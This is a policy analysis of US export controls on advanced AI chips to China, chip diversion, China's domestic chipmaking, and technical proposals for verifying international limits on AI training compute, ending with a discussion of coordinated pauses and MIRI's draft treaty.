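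BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, says that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in another country, such as Singapore. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters had begun to ask whether it still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the document was mostly a clarification. Under the guidance, a Chinese-owned subsidiary cannot buy the chips without a licence but can still rent them from someone else.

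### The rule of 19 November 2026

The next rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dealt with renting access to chips. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public is still commenting on it. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export rule.

The rule regulates the chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand starts with Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner must apply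 for a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as a single system. An operator cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product, because the rule drops the usual exemption for goods with little American content. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

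A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

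The rule also narrows the ways factories can clear chips for designers in countries that now need licences, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It threatens governments as well as companies, because a country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export law.

Export controls do not cover chips that stay in data centres inside the United States, because no export takes place. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in America and use it from China. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it still needs Senate approval and the president's signature (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

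### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The export regulations define it as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because engineers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' speed figures already include that doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts.

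Advertised speeds have one trap. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet says that the speed without it is half as high, and the regulations use the lower figure. For the H100, then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

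For the B200, a Blackwell chip, Nvidia gives 72,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers for a board of eight, or 9,000 each:

9,000 × 4 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

The 8-bit speed of 4,500 in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* also gives a TPP of 36,000. This is far above the limit in the January licensing policy, which covers chips below 21,000 TPP. The H200 is below the limit because it calculates only as fast as the H100.

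The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the usual estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. A Chinese university could still rent enough chips for ordinary research. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if its chips were B200s, and ByteDance's in Norway about six times.

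The bureau has good means of enforcing this rule against data centres, because an operator that loses access to Nvidia has almost no alternative supplier. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that within weeks Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, banks had paused loans, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The bureau is less able to detect violations, because the rule depends on what suppliers know, and they have to find out who ultimately owns a customer that may have reason to hide it.

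### How many chips get through

Estimates of diversion are large and uncertain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, over five times the capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. That is enough to power about 880,000 B200s, at the 1.7 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis allows for each chip and its supporting equipment. The real stock must include many older chips, which provide less computing power per kilowatt.

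Some of SemiAnalysis's evidence is public. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where a server was made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for part of the gap. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines, and SemiAnalysis uses this evidence to trace at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The method is reasonable, but SemiAnalysis is inferring the servers' contents from their price, and only its paying customers can see the rest of its data.

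Black-market prices suggest that leakage still leaves China short of chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that systems with Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, had reached $2.8 million. By 26 November the price was $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Renting had also become harder, because Nvidia had begun to require its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers.

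Even so, Chinese models have stayed only four to nine months behind American ones. In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) attributes this to smuggled and rented chips, distillation and efficient engineering. For example, many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each word, and Alibaba stores its models' parameters at 4-bit precision, which saves memory and computing power but somewhat reduces quality.

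The controls are also not the only cause of China's compute shortage. Even without them, Chinese companies would have fewer chips than American ones because they spend less. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

### China's own chips

Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to market research that Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. For 2026, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips.

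Unit counts overstate how much computing power the Chinese companies supply, because their chips are slower. Huawei announced that the 950PR would do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it 8,000 TPP, about half as much as an H100 and less than a quarter as much as a B200. All 750,000 would total 6 billion TPP, about as much as 167,000 B200s. The 850,000 H200s that American rules could allow into China would provide more than twice as much computing power. By this measure, licensed sales matter more to China's supply in the short term than its largest chip company does.

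Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes with an older type of lithography, and each pass adds cost and another chance to ruin the chip. SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

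China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since designed its own memory. Huawei says the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 8 for the B200. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the gap in useful performance can be wider than the gap in TPP, especially when a model is answering users.

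Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system. This uses more electricity per calculation, which China can supply more easily than most countries, having added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Huawei has also made the 950PR easier to use for developers who wrote their programs for Nvidia's chips.

### China's countermeasures

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and parts of chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers abroad had to stop production for lack of magnets. In October it announced a much wider rule that covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review for advanced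 chips. The rule's design closely followed America's foreign direct product rule.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, both governments backed down. China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States suspended its new affiliates rule, which extended existing restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklists. The US suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The United States had the stronger position in chips but still gave up a control because enforcing it had become too damaging. An AI safety strategy that relied on a threat to withhold chips would face the same counter-threat.

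Beijing has also limited its companies' purchases of chips that Washington allows them to buy. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop ordering some Nvidia products. In August 2026 they let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under individual import licences. The United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That meant mostly Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

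The Chinese government prefers that companies buy from Huawei, which weakens the idea of trading American chips for safety commitments, because the government would have to sign the agreement. Chinese companies would probably accept strict conditions to get Blackwell chips, judging by what they pay on the black market. None of the American rules requires a Chinese buyer to test its models or limit what it builds, but a future agreement could.

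### Buying time or building a competitor

People who defend the controls argue that compute determines how far a developer can advance, and that China would have much more of it without them. They credit the ban on EUV machines with much of Huawei's shortfall against Nvidia. China founded SMIC in 2000 and set a goal in 2014 of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030, well before the controls. On this view, selling China more chips would strengthen its AI companies now without persuading Beijing to give up on its own industry. Beijing protected Huawei's market even when Washington allowed H200 sales, which supports their argument.

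The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies could not buy. A company that can get Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Once it loses access, it has to buy from Huawei and help find the bugs, and its orders pay for the next generation of chips. Chan thinks the controls slow China's AI progress in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later. If so, the United States weakens its chokepoint by using it, and may have the least control over Chinese AI when the models are most dangerous.

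The argument about customers applies much better to finished chips than to the machines that make them. Selling H200s takes orders away from Huawei, whereas selling EUV machines would let SMIC make far more Huawei chips. A government could therefore sell chips freely and still refuse to sell the machines. The critics' best answer is that China also had little reason to develop its own lithography while ASML would sell to it. But lithography takes longer to master than chip design, and the ban on EUV sales, which dates from the first Trump administration, has so far led China to build one prototype.

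How soon the chokepoint ends also depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. Suppose a frontier training run needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI put in its Colossus data centre in 2024. Huawei's planned output of 950PRs for 2026 equals about 379,000 H100s in TPP, enough on paper for three such clusters. In practice the chips go to many customers and work less efficiently together. Still, a determined Chinese government could probably assemble one very large cluster without American chips, so export controls alone could not stop it from training a dangerous model. The controls do limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users or AI agents they can serve.

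If the controls mainly delay China, Huawei's share of computing power should stay small for years. Starting from one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, Huawei would need about eight years to catch up if its output relative to Nvidia's grew 50% a year, and under five if it doubled each year. Growth at the higher rate would support the critics, especially if SMIC also reached 100,000 wafers on schedule. A Chinese EUV machine in commercial production before 2030 would be stronger evidence for them, because EUV machines are the hardest part of the chipmaking process for China to replace.

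If black-market prices for restricted chips fall while enforcement stays tight, Chinese buyers have probably found a good substitute at home, though more smuggling would also lower prices. Sales of Chinese chips abroad would be a later but clearer sign. Once data centres in Malaysia or Brazil can buy Huawei chips at a competitive price, the threat of losing access to Nvidia's will no longer make them turn away Chinese customers.

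The best test of the controls would be a Chinese frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with no smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. If such models fell further behind as the November rule took effect, the controls would be working as their supporters intend. If the lag held steady at a few months, China's chip supply chain would already be good enough for frontier work.

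## Verifying limits on computing when each side distrusts the other

Export controls restrict what China can buy whether or not China agrees to them. But if the United States and China both limited what they train, each would want proof that the other was complying. Researchers have proposed two main designs. In one, the chipmaker builds in monitoring that buyers must accept. In the other, rivals check each other with equipment that both can inspect. Built-in monitoring works only while buyers have no other good supplier. Mutual checking can work even when they do, but it needs far more cooperation, and nobody has yet built most of the equipment.

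### Monitoring built into chips

Many AI chips already have secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved signature, normally the manufacturer's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explains how monitoring could build on this. The approved software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. An inspector who collected the certificates would know directly what the chip had done. A stricter version would make the chip slow down or stop unless an inspector regularly renewed its licence.

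A chip's built-in security features give a clearer view of its work than any other method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this use. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in such features on Intel and AMD chips in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A foreign buyer must also check that the maker added nothing else to the chip. Huawei has worked on similar features, so each bloc could make monitored chips, but neither would have much reason to trust the other's certificates.

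Location checks require less of the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur were moved to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, it could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly. The check cannot show what the chip is computing or who is renting it. It also covers only chips that answer, and Huawei has no reason to make its chips in Shenzhen reply to an American server.

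### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require ways of tracking advanced AI chips after export. The draft's options are facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the rules.

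Beijing took the proposal as a threat. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the chip, hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control. The regulator cited the American demands for location tracking and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote on 5 August that they had no kill switches either and should not have them. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but later in August Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

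Both governments were describing much the same feature. American legislators want to know whether a chip has gone to China, so the chip has to report to somebody its owner does not control. Chinese officials see this as a chip reporting to a foreign government, and they have no way to confirm that it does nothing more. If the chip also required a licence to work, the United States could switch off Chinese data centres. Technical improvements would not remove this objection, because making the tracker or switch more reliable would also make it more effective against China.

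The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Scott backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not released the final text of this one.

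Nvidia has also started tracking chips before the law requires it. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

Tracking built into chips can help the United States police its own exports in Malaysia or Norway, where data centres have almost no alternative to Nvidia. It is a poor basis for an agreement with China, which can refuse tracked chips and buy from Huawei. It could also weaken American control, because Washington can no longer see a customer that switches to Huawei to avoid the tracker.

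### Tracing chips and inspecting data centres

Much of the work on mutual checking goes back to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records detailed enough to explain any snapshot, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a large unmonitored stock. The snapshots depended on the chips' own software, and later researchers have tried to get similar evidence from separate equipment.

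Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions. Did the declared data centres do the work their owners reported? Did that work follow the rules? Did those data centres do anything else? And are there any data centres that nobody declared? A government can cheat if any one of these questions can't be answered reliably, so better sensors in declared data centres do little to stop a government that can hide another one.

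Verification usually starts with a register of chips. Factories report the serial number of each chip, owners report every sale and move, and inspectors check a random sample of chips against the entries. The register shows which data centres need watching, but not what their chips are doing. Inspectors also have to trace older chips from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a register could cover new chips well because few companies make the chips and their memory.

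Separate chip industries would damage the register more than any other part of the system. American inspectors would have to count chips at SMIC, and Chinese inspectors would want to do the same at TSMC in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight verification proposals, only three of which include inspections of chip factories. One of the three, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, also calls for on-site inspectors, cameras, and monitoring inside and outside the chip.

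Inspections of declared data centres depend much less on who made the chips, because inspectors can count Huawei's as easily as Nvidia's. The owner reports the number and type of chips, and inspectors count them, look for hidden rooms and check recordings from tamper-evident cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a permanent presence at data centres, with continuous measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors would inevitably learn other things too, which brings back the old conflict between transparency and security.

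Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Inspectors who remain in doubt can insist that the owner cut the power, which rules out any training. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), MIRI's survey of the field, points out that this is expensive. The same chips may be running hospital software or other valuable services, so most research is on ways to let permitted work continue.

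Inspectors can also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and consider them the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Hundreds of people work on a large model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. One of them might report a violation, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Reports and interviews work equally well in every bloc's data centres, provided the government does not intimidate the staff. They will become less reliable as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is training.

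### Monitoring declared data centres from outside the chip

A model trained in secret is of little use until it or its results leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes monitoring every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. A device on the cable computes hashes of the data passing through, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes but can't be used to work out the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They later choose some at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it against the operator's declaration without showing it to the inspectors.

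Random checks can be surprisingly few. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one about 96% of the time, however much data the centre handles.

The difficult part is building a device that both sides trust, because each would worry that the other had tampered with a shared processor during its design or manufacture. The proposal avoids this problem by splitting the light in the optical fibre, so that the operator can check every hash sent to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else is sent with it. This would work regardless of who made the AI chips. It would not detect secret work directly, and inspectors would still have to make sure that there were no other connections. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers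 could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it exists only as a design.

Electric current can also show what a chip is doing, because training draws power in a different pattern from answering users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a program only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing forbidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs that learned from examples of both kinds of work distinguished them with 97% to 98% accuracy.

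Because the sensor is outside the chip, inspectors could use it on both Chinese and American chips. They would first have to record each type of chip doing permitted work. If those recordings are incomplete or falsified, later results will be unreliable.

The experiment was also very small, with one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips before investigating. One sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest one per server rack as a cheaper option, but fewer sensors would leave larger margins of error.

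Inspectors can recompute part of a declared training run to confirm that it produced the declared model. The developer saves the data, the code and, at regular intervals, copies of the model. Inspectors choose some intervals, repeat the training on a secure cluster from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether they arrive at the copy saved at the end. If a developer divided a run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 100 of them, inspectors who recomputed 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of testing a false one, using 3% of the computing used in the original run.

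Recomputing cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. The recomputed results also rarely match the originals exactly, because large clusters do the same calculation slightly differently each time, so inspectors have to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues think researchers still need better tests for forged records.

Verification is also harder when each bloc makes its own chips. American inspectors could repeat a Chinese training run most closely on Huawei chips, but they would then have to trust Huawei's hardware. They could instead have the developer convert the code for American chips, but the results would match less closely. Simulating the Chinese chip would avoid both problems, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

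### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do. Satellites can find large data centres without the other government's permission, because the buildings need a lot of cooling equipment for their size. In one test they cite, a program that examined images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

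Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, even above 10 megawatts. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, but it has located data centres containing only 15% of the total. It was looking only for the largest sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A cluster like this draws power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. Utilities have already found loads of this size. BC Hydro in British Columbia compared readings from different points on its grid to find stolen electricity, and eventually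 cut the theft by more than 80%. Most of the theft was at cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

This method works on any bloc's chips, but Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data. A government could use it to find private domestic companies that break the rules. A foreign inspector would have to rely on the rival's utilities for data or install separate meters throughout its grid, so the method is much weaker if the government itself is cheating.

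### How much compute could go undeclared

Inspectors need to find only enough chips that the remainder could not complete a forbidden training run in a useful time. The thresholds in proposed treaties range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4's training is usually estimated to have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose that a secret project has one year and uses H100s without interruption, at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. In a year of 31.5 million seconds, each chip can do

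1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore need about 40,000 chips. The table treats every chip as an H100 and compares this number with Epoch AI's count of the world's chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of those chips to China. The power figures use Parshall's estimate of about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Size of forbidden run | H100s needed for a year | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock | Power |
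|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40,000 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 65 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,000 | 0.02% | 0.36% | 6.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 400 | 0.002% | 0.036% | 0.65 MW |

To prevent a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in China, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chips there. For 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.6%. The shares they could miss, just under 4% and 0.4%, would double if the run used 16-bit numbers, which halves the chips' speed, and would be somewhat larger still if equipment failed or sat idle.

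Present knowledge falls well short of this. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after more tracing, on the order of a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for, enough in total for 25 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. New chips could also be left off the register. Huawei's planned 2026 output of 950PR chips equals about 379,000 H100s on paper, and about 11% of that would be enough for one such run.

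The share of compute that can safely go undeclared also shrinks over time. Parshall estimates that training methods are currently improving threefold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability next year with a third of the compute. To keep that capability out of reach, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁶ within two years. For China's present stock, the share that could safely go undeclared would fall from 3.6% to 0.4%.

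Developers can now spread one training run over many small sites, which makes satellites less useful for detecting it. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and about 250 clusters of that size could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Parshall's method would narrow the search in the United States to about 235,000 business premises. Adapted to a one-year search, it implies that about 2,800 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 clusters, assuming that inspectors recognised any cluster they visited. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 25 clusters, and inspectors would need about 26,000 visits for the same chance of finding one. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so this is feasible within one country, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States allowing a rival's inspectors to do it.

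Whether 95% is high enough depends on the penalty. Parshall uses a standard rule under which cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government expected to gain nine times as much from a secret frontier model as it would lose from the penalty, it would cheat unless it thought inspectors had more than a 90% chance of catching it. A high chance of detection can deter cheating even when the penalty is fairly mild, but not when there is no penalty.

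### What stands in the way of mutual checking

Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model parameters and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through an international agreement. Secure facilities and hashes could address much of China's objection, because inspectors would learn whether a model passed without receiving the model. But inspectors would still have to enter data centres, and better equipment would not give the United States an incentive to limit its industry.

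The technical literature covers the relationship between the US and Chinese governments least thoroughly. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and leave open how each would confirm that the other does. Baker and colleagues say that both built-in and external monitoring can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and adversarial tests, which companies and governments could begin before any agreement. The UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using existing chip security features for confidential safety tests.

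Chatham House thinks serious international governance may come only after a crisis. If that crisis came before the new equipment was ready, the two governments would have to rely mostly on satellites, inspectors and informants. Those might be enough to detect a 65-megawatt training site, but probably not one using a tenth as much power.

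## A coordinated pause in AI development

In a coordinated pause, the leading developers, or the states that govern them, would stop or cap the development of more powerful AI at the same time. This would give safety researchers time without any developer needing a lead, because none could overtake another during the pause. But a pause needs wide participation, and each side has to be able to tell whether the other has stopped. Inspectors who could spot a 65-megawatt training site would be most useful under an agreement to stop such training.

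### From six months to several decades

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first signatories, about 1,100 people, included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called for a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but did not say what those governments should do about a country that let its companies continue. No leading developer stopped training, and Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023.

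Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because, unlike most critics, he thought the letter didn't go far enough. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but far too little, because a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

The Future of Life Institute's next attempt, in October 2025, had no time limit. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they include five Nobel laureates, the world's two most cited scientists, and politicians from the left and right. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' polling, 64%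 agreed with the statement and only 5% supported the status quo.

The statement would not restrict ordinary AI tools, which helps explain its broad support. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and in a divided world Washington and Beijing might each consult their own scientists. It also does not define where superintelligence begins, so a company could sincerely try to obey the ban while training ever stronger models, and discover only afterwards that it had broken it.

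MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is intended to solve this problem by limiting the inputs used to build a model, because nobody can predict exactly what the resulting model will be able to do.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban starts at about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, so it is much stricter than the 2023 letter. People could keep using most existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

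To enforce the limits, the coalition behind the treaty would locate existing chips, track new ones, and require any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 2.5 × 10²² FLOP per chip per year, the rate worked out earlier for a secret project, they would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in about nine days, so inspectors would miss many of the runs that need approval. A group of 40 chips, worth about $1.25 million, could complete a forbidden run in a year.

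MIRI's draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help developers evade the monitoring. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs they approved, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. They would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. MIRI thinks this is manageable because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills.

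The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but MIRI wants to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and both countries would keep the right to gather their own evidence. The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI safe, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

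States that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by economic sanctions and visa bans. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project.

### Which clauses need a dominant coalition

The draft contains an arms control agreement between two rivals and a non-proliferation regime that the two would impose on everyone else. Only the non-proliferation regime needs a dominant coalition.

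| Clause | What the United States and China can do themselves | What requires power over other states |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Restrict their own developers | Restrict anyone else with about 40 H100s |
| Chip register | Declare their own chips and open their factories | Get Taiwan, South Korea and chip owners elsewhere to report |
| Inspections | Admit each other's inspectors | Put inspectors in third countries |
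| Research ban | Police their own laboratories | Stop researchers from moving to a country without a ban |
| Penalties for refusal | Resume their own development if the other cheats | Withhold chips, impose sanctions and disrupt projects |

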